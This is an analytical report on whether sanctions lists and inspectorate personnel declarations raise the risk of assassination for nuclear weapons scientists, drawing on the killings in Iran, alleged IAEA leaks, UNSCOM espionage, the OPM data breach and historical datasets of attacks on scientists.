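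Tehranchi's listing is less clear. According to the Institute, the Treasury sanctioned him in 2019, but he is not among the 14 people named in the March 2019 announcement. Frontline dates the US sanctions against him to 2020. The Institute also reports that the US Commerce Department added him in March 2020 to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the people and organisations on it. Seven of the 11 had therefore appeared on a public list if the Entity List counts, but only six had definitely appeared on one that freezes assets.

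The Institute mentions no sanctions against the other four: Bakouei Ketrimi, Seyed Amir Hossein Feghhi, Abdolhamid Minouchehr and Ahmadreza Zolfaghari. In October 2025, more than three months after Bakouei Ketrimi's death, the United States sanctioned a physicist with almost the same name, but Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, says they are different people. The Institute seems to have confused the two, since it credits Bakouei Ketrimi with the other man's doctorate and foreign postings.

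Inspectors could avoid mistakes like this in personnel declarations by collecting birth dates or identity numbers, but those details would also make an attacker who obtained a declaration surer of having the right person.

| Killed | Scientist or official | First UN or US listing | Time from listing to death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | Alimohammadi, Shahriari, Rezaeinejad, Ahmadi Roshan | None in the UN annexes of 2006–2007 | – |
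| November 2020 | Fakhrizadeh | UN, March 2007 | Over 13 years |
| June 2025 | Abbasi-Davani | UN, March 2007 | 18 years |
| June 2025 | Asgari, Borji, Hashemitabar, Motalebizadeh | US, March 2019 | 6 years |
| June 2025 | Tehranchi | US Entity List, March 2020 | 5 years |
| June 2025 | Seddighi Saber | US, May 2025 | 6 weeks |
| June 2025 | Bakouei Ketrimi, Feghhi, Minouchehr, Zolfaghari | None in the Institute's profiles | – |
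| February 2026 | Mozaffarinia | US, May 2013 | Nearly 13 years |
| February 2026 | Jabal Amelian | Not in the US announcement of October 2025 | – |
| March 2026 | Fouladvand | US, October 2025 | 6 months |

The attacks of 2010 to 2012 give the least support to the idea that lists cause killings. The UN had named only one of the five targets, Abbasi-Davani, and he was the only one who survived. The attackers must have found the other four another way.

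Israel may have identified some of the scientists through their academic publications. Ten of Israel's 11 had held university posts, and many had published widely. Feghhi, Minouchehr and Zolfaghari, three of the four with no known listing, had all written papers with Shahriari, whom attackers had killed in 2010. Anyone who looked up his co-authors would have found them. This does not prove that Israel found them that way, but it shows that keeping scientists off a list does little to hide them if they publish.

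### People on the lists who were not attacked

The UN annexes of December 2006 and March 2007 together named 27 people. Many were not scientists. The UN entries that the Swiss economic affairs office reproduces (SECO, 2025) include a vice admiral and a deputy interior minister. At least four of the 27 later came under attack. Two were the scientists Abbasi-Davani and Fakhrizadeh. The other two were the generals Qasem Soleimani, whom a US drone killed in Baghdad in 2020, and Mohammad Reza Zahedi, who died in an Israeli strike on Damascus in 2024. At most 23 were never attacked, and the number may be lower because the wars of 2025 and 2026 killed many commanders.

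About 11 of the 27 worked mainly on the nuclear side, as scientists, managers or heads of institutions. Of these, only Abbasi-Davani and Fakhrizadeh are among the dead scientists named above.

Four of the 14 people on the US list of March 2019 died in June 2025. The other ten are not among the 11 dead named by Israel, the eight others named in the Institute's study or the officials named in the IDF's statement of February 2026. But a failed attack may not become public, and neither Israel nor the Institute mentioned the attack on Fouladvand in their lists of the dead, so at most ten of the 14 escaped attack.

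A crude calculation makes the 2019 US list look extremely dangerous. Four of the 14 people on it, or 29 percent, were killed in June 2025. The other seven of Israel's 11 came from the rest of SPND's past and present staff. If there were 1,500 staff in all, seven deaths among the remaining 1,486 is about 0.5 percent, which would make someone on the list about 60 times as likely to be killed as a colleague who was not on it.

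But by the same method, the US list would appear more than twice as dangerous as Israel's own list of 100 people, about 11 percent of whom died. That makes no sense, because Israel's planners used their own list. The US list had a higher death rate because it was short and included several of the senior weapons experts Israel also targeted. Four of its 14 people were officials of companies that supplied SPND, and none of them was among the 11 people on Israel's list who died. Israel seems to have chosen people for their work, whether or not the United States had sanctioned them.

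A personnel declaration would differ from both lists because it would normally include everyone who did the restricted work, from the director to the newest engineer. Most of them would be much less attractive targets, so the 29 percent cannot be used to predict what would happen to them.

### The delays between listing and killing

Most attacks did not come soon after the lists appeared, which suggests that the attackers were not waiting for names. Attackers killed Fakhrizadeh more than 13 years after the UN listed him and 12 years after the United States did. In 2018, Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had shown Fakhrizadeh's photograph on television and told viewers to remember his name. The four men on the March 2019 list died more than six years after it came out.

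Israeli officials gave other reasons for the timing of the 2025 attacks. An air force general told Mekhennet and colleagues that Israel finally had an "operational opportunity". Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and Syria's government had fallen in December 2024. The general said the plans became very concrete after those two events.

Seddighi Saber appears to be the exception. Israel bombed his home 32 days after the United States listed him, and killed him 11 days after that. But the commander who spoke to Frontline said the planning had taken years, so the target list was probably well advanced by May 2025. His name was also public before the listing, because the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, citing intelligence sources, had linked him to a weapons experiment in 2012, in an article that the Institute quotes. The U.S. Department of State sanctioned two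 other SPND officials on the same day as him, and neither was among Israel's 11.

Fouladvand, by contrast, was first attacked in June 2025, more than three months before a second *Fact Sheet* from the U.S. Department of State (2025), dated 1 October, announced sanctions against him. The attack may have drawn US officials' attention to him. He was dead six months later, and comparing only the dates of listing and death would wrongly suggest that the sanctions put him in danger.

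That announcement also lists Mozaffarinia as the current director of SPND. Five months later, the IDF called him a former chairman and named Jabal Amelian as chairman. Either the job changed hands in between or one government was wrong. Published lists are often out of date, and an attacker who relied on one might kill someone who had already left the post.

### One archive behind the list and the attacks

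In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large part of the records of the Amad Plan. The US government used these records to draw up its sanctions list of March 2019. Its announcement says that the archive "revealed the names of some of the individuals sanctioned today". At a State Department briefing quoted in Daily Alert's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Named in Nuclear Archive Exposed by Israel* (2019), an official said that the United States had first learned some of the names from the archive. In *New U.S. Sanctions Put Spotlight on Iranian Research Institute*, an article for *Science*, Stone (2019) also wrote that the names seemed to come from the records Israel took.

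The archive probably contributed to Tehranchi's listing too. FDD (2020), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, judged that the archive had likely informed that March's additions to the Entity List.

Many of the records are minutes of meetings, which show who did what. According to the Institute, Asgari's name is on the record of a meeting of the programme's top technical committee in 2000. Motalebizadeh and Borji both attended an important meeting on 30 August 2003. One photograph shows Tehranchi at a test of X-ray equipment for filming explosions. At a series of meetings in August and September 2003, as Iran was preparing to hide and scale down the programme, Tehranchi urged his colleagues to document everything they had done, and Israel and the United States later learned what he had done from some of those documents.

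The archive could explain much of the overlap even if the list played no part. US officials used it to find names to sanction, and Israeli analysts used it to learn about possible targets, so the same people could be both sanctioned and targeted. Israel had held the archive for 14 months when the list came out, and had supplied the evidence for some of it. For an attacker in that position, *p*₁ and *p*₀ in the formula for added exposure are almost equal. Ben Taleblu noted at the time that the archive also contained people whom the United States had not yet penalised, so Israel knew of some whom no US list had named.

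Nobody outside the two governments can say which names came from the archive. Israel did not yet have the archive during the attacks of 2010 to 2012, so it cannot have used it for those, and its files also drew on spies and other sources. The Associated Press reported in December 2011 that Iran had identified Hashemitabar to the IAEA as working in the nuclear programme but would not let inspectors question him. Iran has accused the IAEA of leaking scientists' names, but by 2012 any intelligence service could have read the names of Hashemitabar and Seddighi Saber in the press.

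The archive shows that a state's own personnel records can expose its scientists. Iran never declared these people's work to an inspectorate in this detail, but its government recorded the details and stored them in one place, and Israel stole them. A state that compiles a declaration naming its scientists creates another such record at home, which could be stolen even if the inspectorate protects its copy.

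### What a public list could still have added

The sanctions lists could still have helped an attacker confirm who someone was. Of the entries OFAC published for 13 people in March 2019, seven include a full birth date, eight include a passport or national identity number, and none gives a home address. Israel probably had most of this information already, but a less capable attacker might not have.

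A sanctions entry may also make an attack easier to justify, because the attacker can cite the UN's or the United States' public description of the target as a weapons scientist. News reports of the deaths of Tehranchi and Abbasi-Davani mentioned the sanctions. There is no evidence that this consideration influenced Israel's choice of targets, and any evidence would be hard to find because it would be in private discussions among ministers.

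A confidential personnel declaration under an arms agreement would be less useful for this purpose than a sanctions list, because the public would not see it and it might name people doing entirely legal work. Sanctions are a public accusation, and the State Department warned Iranian scientists in 2019 that weapons work put their reputations and finances at risk. A declaration would be more useful to an attacker as information, especially about people whom foreign intelligence services had not yet noticed.

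The killings of 2026 make the risk to junior staff harder to dismiss. In June 2025 Israel concentrated on a dozen veterans, 11 of whom had an average age of 60. A list of junior staff would add little danger if attackers targeted only veterans, but Kia was young and almost unknown. If an enemy is also trying to kill the experts' potential replacements, it needs names that it may not already have, and a laboratory's full roster would supply them.

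According to the Institute, Israel used social media during the June 2025 war to warn a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. It also offered rewards to informants. A list of employees would let a government send such threats directly to each person, at far less cost than an air strike.

### The reward offer of November 2026

A US reward offer from November 2026 suggests that Iran's enemies do not yet know everyone who matters in its nuclear programme, despite Israel's success in 2025. On 6 November, Rewards for Justice, a State Department programme that pays informants, offered up to $20 million and possible relocation for information about the nuclear programme. The offer covers "facilities, equipment, and associated personnel, such as those in the scientific community", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US offers reward of up to $20 million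 for information on Iran*. It also covers the movement of any of these.

US Central Command, which was running the American side of the war, advertised the reward on X and also mentioned the scientists (Gulf News' *US announces $20 million reward for intel on Iran's nuclear programme* (2026)). Press TV's *‘Recruiting accomplices for crime’* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, reported that the Iranian government strongly condemned the scheme.

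The United States would have little reason to include scientists in the offer if it knew the name and location of every one it cared about, but the offer does not show that it lacked names. It might know who the scientists are but not where they have gone after eight months of war. It might also hope to recruit some of them, which would fit the promise of relocation. The offer also covers equipment and uranium, and it lists no criteria for earning the full $20 million. The State Department's stated concern was that the IAEA could no longer keep track of Iran's centrifuges and other key components.

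Any older list would have become less useful over the previous 18 months, because Israel had killed many of the people it knew best and Iran would have replaced at least some of them with people foreign services knew less well. In the formula, *p*₀ would be lower for the replacements, so leaking their names would add more to their risk than leaking Fakhrizadeh's name would have added to his.

A reward on this scale could also make a leak more likely. Rewards for Justice has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people since 1984, an average of about $2 million each, and it promises to keep its sources secret. If Iran gave an inspectorate a list of its nuclear staff while such an offer stood, every official and technician with access to the list would have a financial incentive to leak it.

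## Leaks from inspectorates and personnel files, alleged and documented

Since at least 2011, Iranian officials have accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of exposing their scientists to assassins. If they are right, *L*, the chance that a list reaches an attacker, is high even for an inspectorate with strict rules. But the accusations cover three different kinds of disclosure: the IAEA printing a name in a report that many governments receive, somebody giving a name to a journalist, and an inspector secretly passing one to a foreign intelligence service. Anyone can check the report for a printed name, and a leak to the press produces an article, but a secret transfer may leave no public trace.

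### The accusations of 2011 and 2012

At a conference in Tehran on the Palestinian intifada in the autumn of 2011, Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of secretly giving Iranian scientists' names to "the Zionists", who he said then killed them. He attributed the claim to Iranian investigations, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Ahmadinejad accuses IAEA of releasing list of Iranian scientists*. The article includes no evidence from those investigations and no reply from the agency.

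On 8 November 2011 the IAEA sent its board a report with a long annex on signs that Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. Ten days later Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the agency, released a letter to its director general, Yukiya Amano, in which he accused the agency of making scientists targets for assassination by publishing their names. But Kreider and Momtaz (2011), in *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran*, found that the report named only one scientist and mentioned researchers at three universities without naming them. The agency declined to comment on the alleged danger.

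The annex named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, but the Security Council had already put him on a public sanctions list in 2007, so the annex can have given an attacker very little new information. The report also came too late to explain most of the attacks. By July 2011 attackers had already killed three scientists and wounded Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani. The only scientist killed soon after the report was Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, in January 2012, and the report had not named him.

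Soltanieh had a better case about leaks to the press. The Jerusalem Post's *'IAEA report threatens lives of Iranian scientists'* describes his charge that the agency had leaked the report early to the United States, Britain and France. Some of the report's contents did appear in Western media before 8 November, so someone had leaked them, though not necessarily anyone at the agency. In the letter, quoted in The Jewish Chronicle, he reserved the right to seek damages from the IAEA for injuries to people in Iran.

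The killing of Ahmadi Roshan brought new claims that information about scientists had been secretly passed on. An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman said that people posing as inspectors had identified scientists and given their names to terrorist groups, in remarks reproduced by the American blog emptywheel. In Democracy Now!'s *Iran* (2012), Mohammad Khazaee, Iran's ambassador to the UN, said he suspected the killers had used the UN sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews with scientists. He also said that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met inspectors. However, Ahmadi Roshan worked at the Natanz enrichment plant, which inspectors visited regularly, so a recent meeting would have been unremarkable.

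Soltanieh wrote to the chairman of the agency's board that month. His letter, in IAEA's *Comunicación de fecha 9 de febrero de 2012* (2012), asked member states to take concrete measures against attacks on scientists but did not repeat the charge. If Iran had evidence against an inspector, the board would have been the obvious place to present it.

Some names reached the press with a reference to the IAEA. A 2012 *Süddeutsche Zeitung* article about Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, quoted by the Institute for Science and International Security, also named a second man and reported that the IAEA knew who both men were. The newspaper's intelligence sources therefore knew both the names and what was in the agency's files.

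The names did not necessarily come from the IAEA, because governments had given the agency much of what it knew about weapons work in Iran. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) attributes the information to a number of member states, the agency's own efforts and Iran. If a name appeared in both an IAEA file and an Israeli one, Israel might have been the source for both.

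### The accusations since 2025

In June 2025, shortly before the war, an Iranian outlet published documents that were supposed to prove collusion between Israel and Rafael Grossi, director general of the IAEA. The Jerusalem Post described them as public records of Grossi's visits to Israel, letters and emails about routine consultations with Israel's ambassador to the agency, and the ambassador's personal emails. It concluded that they showed no breach of Grossi's duty to be neutral. The newspaper is Israeli, but the correspondence it describes is normal for any ambassador to the agency, and its description mentions no list of scientists.

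Iran also objected to the agency's use of documents from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Grossi has said that the agency checked them independently. The Jerusalem Post suggested that Iran may have hacked the ambassador's emails. If so, the episode is better evidence that states steal correspondence with the IAEA than that the IAEA gives secrets away.

After the war, Hassan Mohseni Fard, Iran's consul general in India, made the most serious accusation. He told journalists that IAEA personnel had made the killing of 16 scientists possible by systematically leaking information and providing addresses. *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths* (Singh, 2025) reports that he also complained that the agency used up to a quarter of its monitors on Iran's nuclear sites. That would show how heavily the agency inspected Iran, but it is not evidence of a leak. Inspectors account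 for nuclear material and visit facilities, and they have no obvious reason to collect home addresses. Israeli planners have said they found the scientists' homes through years of espionage.

Other accusations have concerned the locations of nuclear sites. Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog's credibility* (2025) reports that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in November 2025 that the first site struck in June was a plant making fuel plates for a research reactor, and that only the IAEA had known its location. The strike is weaker evidence of a leak than it would be if that were true, because the plant's builders and staff also knew where it was, and Israel had been spying on Iran's nuclear programme for decades.

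Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna made a similar charge to the agency's board on 8 September 2026. Its *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026) alleged that breaches of confidentiality had disclosed sensitive information, which others then used to sabotage nuclear facilities. The statement gave no example and did not mention scientists' names. A second statement delivered that day, also titled *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), mentioned assassinated scientists but did not blame the agency for their deaths. In November, Eslami told Russia Today that Grossi had in effect become part of the enemy and was passing information to it. Anadolu Agency's *İran* reports no example of such information.

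The agency's public replies have done little to settle the matter. Grossi told the board in September 2025 that he had "continuously and systematically reached out to Iran" to address its concerns (IAEA, 2025). A year later, Farrey (2026), speaking for France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, praised the agency's work as professional, independent and impartial. The United States had bombed Iran that year, so its praise was unlikely to reassure Iranians.

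### Who can read what at the IAEA

The IAEA's rules protect what inspectors collect much better than what the agency puts into reports. In February 2021, two months after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran sent the agency a long complaint about confidentiality. IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) quotes Iran's safeguards agreement as forbidding the agency to give information to "any State, organization or person", with two exceptions. Staff may see what they need for their safeguards duties, and the 35-state Board of Governors may receive specific information, in both cases only as far as the agency's work requires.

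The agency must also request only the minimum information it needs. If Iran considers a facility's design particularly sensitive, inspectors can study the documents in Iran without taking a copy. A state can ask the agency to classify a document as confidential, and the agency may not declassify it without that state's consent. Staff must keep confidential information secret even after they leave the agency.

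A list of scientists would fall under the same rules. An inspector preparing an interview could read the relevant names, while a colleague working on another country should not be able to. But if the agency included a name in a report to the board, many more people could read it. Iran complained that more than 1,000 users from all the member states could open its confidential reports on an agency website called GovAtom, including some who had left their diplomatic missions but still had active accounts.

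Marking a report as restricted has not kept it private. The IAEA's November 2011 report was marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only", but newspapers published parts of it before its release. In a reply reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication du 8 décembre 2011 reçue de la mission permanente* (2012), Iran complained that the whole report had appeared on an outside website almost as soon as it came out, and objected to the amount of technical detail, such as the number of centrifuges. For a name in such a report, *L* is close to 1. An inspectorate can avoid most of this danger by leaving names out of its reports, as the IAEA almost entirely did in 2011.

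In its 2021 complaint, Iran accused former agency officials of breaking their duty of confidentiality, but it did not accuse the agency of giving scientists' names to anyone. Iran proposed sharing reports only with states on the board, investigating alleged breaches and creating a confidentiality commission like the one at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It also wanted the agency to publish reports only with Iran's consent.

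### How intelligence services used the Iraq inspections

Iraq complained for years that UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate of the 1990s, was spying for the United States. The complaint was partly true, though Iraq had a motive to discredit inspectors who were finding its weapons programmes.

UNSCOM had no spies or aircraft of its own. Governments lent and paid most of its inspectors, and the United States flew U-2 spy planes for it. From the mid-1990s, some inspection teams carried radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi security units they suspected of hiding weapons and documents from them. Israel, Britain and the United States helped with the equipment or with interpreting the recordings. The United States took over the eavesdropping in 1998, and an American inspector who had helped run it said that UNSCOM then lost control of the material collected.

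In January 1999 US officials told the *New York Times* that American spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's inspection teams. In March the *Washington Post* reported that US intelligence had also hidden listening devices in the equipment that transmitted pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites. The devices intercepted Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge, so the head of an inspectorate could honestly deny a leak that was taking place.

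Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, told Swedish radio in 2002 that the United States and other governments had wanted information beyond the inspectors' mandate. This included Saddam Hussein's whereabouts, which Ekéus said would interest anyone who wanted to target Saddam personally. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included the security organisations that UNSCOM had been investigating. Some analysts concluded that the planners had used knowledge from inspections, although they would have had other sources.

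None of these accounts shows that anyone used UNSCOM's records to attack the weapons staff listed in them. But a government that could put spies on the inspection teams and plant devices in their equipment could probably also have copied the records.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999 and made the new inspectors UN employees. Hans Blix accepted intelligence from governments but said that UNMOVIC would not trade information in return. These changes made the inspectors less dependent on their own governments, but someone could still bug the equipment.

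### Stolen personnel files

In November 2012 a hacker group calling itself Parastoo published contact details for more than 100 experts who had worked with the IAEA, and demanded an investigation of Israel's reactor at Dimona. The agency confirmed that the hackers had stolen the information from an old server, which it had since shut down. The theft shows that an inspectorate can lose names from a machine it no longer uses, although these experts were not weapons scientists whom a state had declared.

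A much larger theft hit the US Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency. In 2015 it announced that intruders had taken the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. They had also taken files from background investigations, which the government uses to decide whom to trust with secrets. These files covered 21.5 million people, of whom 19.7 million had applied for an investigation and most of the rest were applicants' spouses or partners. US officials suspected China, whose government denied responsibility.

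The stolen data included Social Security numbers and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. Applicants had to list past addresses, relatives and foreign contacts, and answer questions about debts, drug use and mental health treatment. A killer could use the addresses, but a recruiter or blackmailer would find the answers about debts and relatives more useful. A personnel declaration would need to include very little of this information.

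The office had discovered one intrusion in March 2014 and expelled the hackers that May, but it did not notice that another intruder had just entered with a contractor's login. That intruder stayed until April 2015. The office had neglected basic precautions, such as requiring more than a password from everyone who logged in, and it kept millions of files on a network that many people used. An inspectorate could keep a list of 5,000 people on a computer with no outside connection, so the theft does not show that every list will leak. But a government with some of the world's best hackers lost the files of its own cleared staff, so other governments should not assume they can protect theirs.

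The theft also endangered people whose names were missing from the files. The CIA kept its own personnel records, but the *Washington Post* reported in September 2015 that the agency had withdrawn some officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution. Anyone with the stolen records could compare them with a list of the embassy's diplomats, and a supposed diplomat with no State Department file might be a spy. A declaration that left out a state's most secret weapons designers could expose them in the same way if an attacker also had the laboratory's staff directory.

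### Why fear of a leak closes access

A name may be of little use to inspectors without access to the person. Iran identified Seyed Asghar Hashemitabar to the IAEA but reportedly would not let the agency question him. He headed a detonation group in Iran's defence ministry, according to a December 2011 Associated Press report that the Institute for Science and International Security cites.

The report came a month after Soltanieh's letter. Iran may have feared for Hashemitabar's safety, or it may equally have feared his answers, since a detonation expert could have explained a good deal about weapons work. Iran would have noticed that a name it had given the agency was now in the press, regardless of who had told the reporters.

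A government decides whether to give names based on its own estimate of *L*, so even an estimate that is much too high determines what inspectors see. The agency cannot easily correct the estimate, because it cannot prove that nobody has ever passed on a name. Killings also look like stronger evidence of a leak than they are. Suppose the IAEA knows 90 percent of a country's senior nuclear scientists. If it never leaks anything, about 90 percent of the senior scientists who die in attacks will still be people it knew. If its files were the attackers' only source, the figure would be 100 percent. The death of a scientist whom the agency knew should therefore raise the odds of a leak by only about a tenth, but the victim's colleagues will probably treat it as much stronger evidence.

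The officials who decide whether to approve a list also have personal reasons to be cautious. If they approve it and someone on it dies, colleagues may blame them, whereas the whole government shares the diplomatic consequences of a refusal.

Fear can also make a declaration less accurate. In September 2012 Abbasi-Davani, by then the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the newspaper *al-Hayat* that Iran had sometimes given false information to protect its nuclear work from foreign spies. False information is worse for inspectors than an open refusal, because they may not realise that anything is missing.

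Access shrank much further after the June 2025 war, though fear of leaks was only one possible reason. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June because of the danger to them, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation, according to IAEA (2025). Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that by November Iran had let inspectors return to undamaged facilities such as the Bushehr reactor, but not to the bombed sites. Iran had also given no information about its stock of enriched uranium. In a February 2026 reply quoted by IAEA (2026), Iran wrote that applying safeguards normally "would be inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations".

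### Fear as a pretext

Iran's critics can reply that it uses security as an excuse, because its officials gave several other reasons for refusing access in 2026. In June a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could visit the bombed sites only if sanctions ended, the Turkish news site Haberler reported in *İran'dan UAEA'nın nükleer tesis denetimi açıklamasına yalanlama* (2026). On 7 September Grossi said Iran had told the agency it would not cooperate until wider negotiations produced an agreement, according to Haberler's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi* (2026).

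Two days later Iran's ambassador to the agency told the board that Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not safely carry them out while attacks continued. *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026) did not mention leaks as a reason. Iran was clearly using access as a bargaining chip, since lifting sanctions would not make a bombed building safer or an inspector less likely to leak information, but the danger was also real.

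After the IAEA board voted on 9 September to refer the case to the Security Council, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Gharibabadi, complained that the United States and Israel had disrupted inspections by attacking the sites. He said the disruption had then become a pretext for a resolution (Anadolu Agency, *İran Dışişleri Bakan Yardımcısı'ndan UAEA Yönetim Kurulu'nda alınan karara tepki*).

An inspectorate can test whether a state's fear of leaks is sincere by offering it better protection and seeing whether it gives more access. Some of Iran's 2021 requests, such as letting fewer people read reports, would make leaks less likely. A veto over publication would also help a state hide violations, so an inspectorate could refuse that and grant the rest. It could also offer to read a list of names on the state's premises without taking a copy, as the IAEA can already do with sensitive designs.

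A state that rejected this offer could no longer cite the security of the inspectorate's files as its reason. It could still object to the interviews, since a spy on the inspection team could learn a scientist's face and workplace without copying anything.

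## Attacks on weapons scientists since 1944: numbers, effects and law

One country appears to have carried out most of the attacks on scientists in Iran, and other states may behave differently. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark describe their record of nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which a state targeted scientists working on another country's weapons. At least four states were responsible, and the scientists worked for nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, but the record also lists Britain and the Soviet Union as attackers. Since 1950 the most frequent victims have worked for Egypt, Iran and Iraq.

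### What the count includes

Jordan and Whitlark count nearly 100 scientists whom a state captured, threatened, injured or killed while trying to keep weapons of mass destruction from an adversary, so the total includes people who survived. Their examples include the bombing of an Italian engineer's home and company in 1980, allegedly by Mossad, as a warning to Europeans who were helping Iraq.

Jordan and Whitlark's dataset also includes the race to capture German scientists at the end of the Second World War. Britain held ten of these scientists for six months at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. Jordan and Whitlark do not specify how they count groups. If each prisoner is a separate case, Farm Hall makes up about a tenth of the dataset, but if the whole operation is one case, it hardly affects the total.

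Whitlark gave a much lower figure, 48, in a November 2022 talk, recorded as NDISC's *Targeting the Talent* (2022). According to a summary by NDISC, the security studies centre at the University of Notre Dame that hosted the talk, she described all 48 as killings. The two figures could easily be compatible, because the war of June 2025 added between 11 and 19 deaths, depending on the source, and captures, threats and injuries could account for most of the remaining difference.

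But some of the 48 may have been captures, since the underlying paper's subtitle refers to both killing and capturing. Jordan and Whitlark may also have found more old cases since 2022. Jordan's CV, published by Georgia Tech, lists the paper as a work in progress.

Even deaths are hard to count. Between 2010 and 2020, attackers killed five well-known figures in Iran's nuclear programme. The Institute for Science and International Security counts six deaths before June 2025, perhaps because it includes Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a physicist who died in unexplained circumstances in 2007. Jordan and Whitlark count ten since 2007. These counts differ by a factor of two even though Iran is closely watched, so the figures for earlier decades must be very rough.

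### Attacks by terrorists

Non-state groups have also carried out attacks. De Cauwer, Barten and colleagues (2023), in *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry*, searched the Global Terrorism Database, which holds more than 200,000 incidents drawn from news reports. They found 91 attacks on nuclear targets between 1970 and 2020, with 19 deaths. Only 12 of the attacks (13 percent) targeted scientists or engineers, and most of those on scientists were assassinations. Anti-nuclear extremists carried out 39 attacks, mainly on installations and building sites, and killed one person.

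Twelve attacks in half a century is about one every four years worldwide. If the industry employed an average of 100,000 scientists and engineers, an assumed and probably low figure, each faced a risk of about 1 in 400,000 a year. If a published list multiplied that risk by ten for 5,000 covered personnel, there would be one extra attack about every nine years.

The true risk is probably higher, because the database has no records for 1993 and its compilers think they under-reported incidents before 1990. De Cauwer and colleagues searched it for words such as "nuclear" and "uranium", so they would have missed an attack on a physicist if the entry contained none of their search terms. They also left out the 1984 murder of Enrique Casas, a Spanish senator and nuclear physicist, because the motive was mainly political.

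The database also omits plots that never led to an attack. De Cauwer and colleagues mention one in which members of the Belgian network behind the 2015 Paris and 2016 Brussels attacks followed a senior director of a nuclear research plant at Mol, probably because they were planning a kidnapping. The network evidently found the director without a list of the plant's employees, but it might have needed one to identify a junior colleague with access to the same material.

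Adding the 12 attacks to Jordan and Whitlark's total could count some attacks twice. The terrorism database excludes attacks by states, but it can be hard to tell who planted a bomb. De Cauwer and colleagues include four incidents in Iran and 22 worldwide by unknown attackers. An unclaimed bombing in Tehran could therefore appear in one dataset as terrorism and in the other as an Israeli attack.

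### Why these figures cannot measure the risk from a list

Neither dataset appears to record whether a victim's name was on a list. De Cauwer and colleagues recorded each incident's date, place, target, weapon, type of attacker, casualties and cost of damage. Jordan and Whitlark do not mention lists in their description of their data. Both pairs of figures also cover only people who were attacked, with no count of similar scientists who were not.

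Even a perfect record of the victims would be hard to interpret without knowing how many scientists were on a public list and how many similar ones were not. Suppose that 60 of 100 victims had been on a list. If 600 scientists were on the list and 400 similar ones were not, attackers reached 10 percent of each group, and being on the list made no visible difference. If 4,000 similar scientists were not on the list, the same attacks reached only 1 percent of them, and being on the list was associated with ten times the risk.

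Even a tenfold difference could be misleading if, as with the US sanctions on Iranian weapons experts, the list names people whom an attacker would choose anyway. A researcher could reduce this problem by matching each victim with several colleagues of similar rank and field who were not attacked, and comparing what share of each group had been on a list. Epidemiologists study rare diseases this way because it doesn't require counting the whole population. With nearly 100 cases, the study might detect a doubling of the risk, but it would probably miss an increase of 10 or 20 percent.

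It would also be limited to public lists, because a researcher could not tell which victims a secret leak had exposed. Anyone estimating the added exposure from a confidential declaration has to reason from what the list contains and who might want it.

### The Osenberg list

In 1945 the Allies used a German personnel list to find scientists. Germany had sent many of its researchers to fight but later wanted them back for weapons work. Werner Osenberg, an engineer who ran the planning office of the Reich Research Council, had used a central register of experts to recall about 5,000 scientists and technicians from military service. The authorities had checked the politics of everyone on his list.

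In March 1945 a Polish laboratory technician found pieces of the list in an improperly flushed toilet, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *World War II*. Schumm, writing for History.com, places the toilet at Bonn University. Internet-in-a-Box's *Operation Paperclip* adds that the list reached MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, which passed it to the Americans. Robert Staver, a US Army major in London, then used it to compile a shorter list of people to capture and interrogate, with the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun at the top. These popular accounts may have copied one another, so the toilet story deserves some caution.

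Staver originally meant only to interview the scientists, but on 22 May 1945 he had a cable sent to the Pentagon urging the evacuation of the German technicians and their families, partly for their value in the war against Japan. The interviews turned into Operation Paperclip, which brought about 1,600 Germans to the United States and showed that a list made for interviews can be used equally well for recruitment.

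The list's effect is harder to judge. Von Braun surrendered to American troops in early May on his own initiative, so the Americans did not need a list to find him. The list was probably more useful for identifying engineers unknown outside Germany. The Americans also had an army in Germany that could search for people. A foreign intelligence service working secretly in a hostile country would need much more than names, as Israel's years of preparation in Iran showed.

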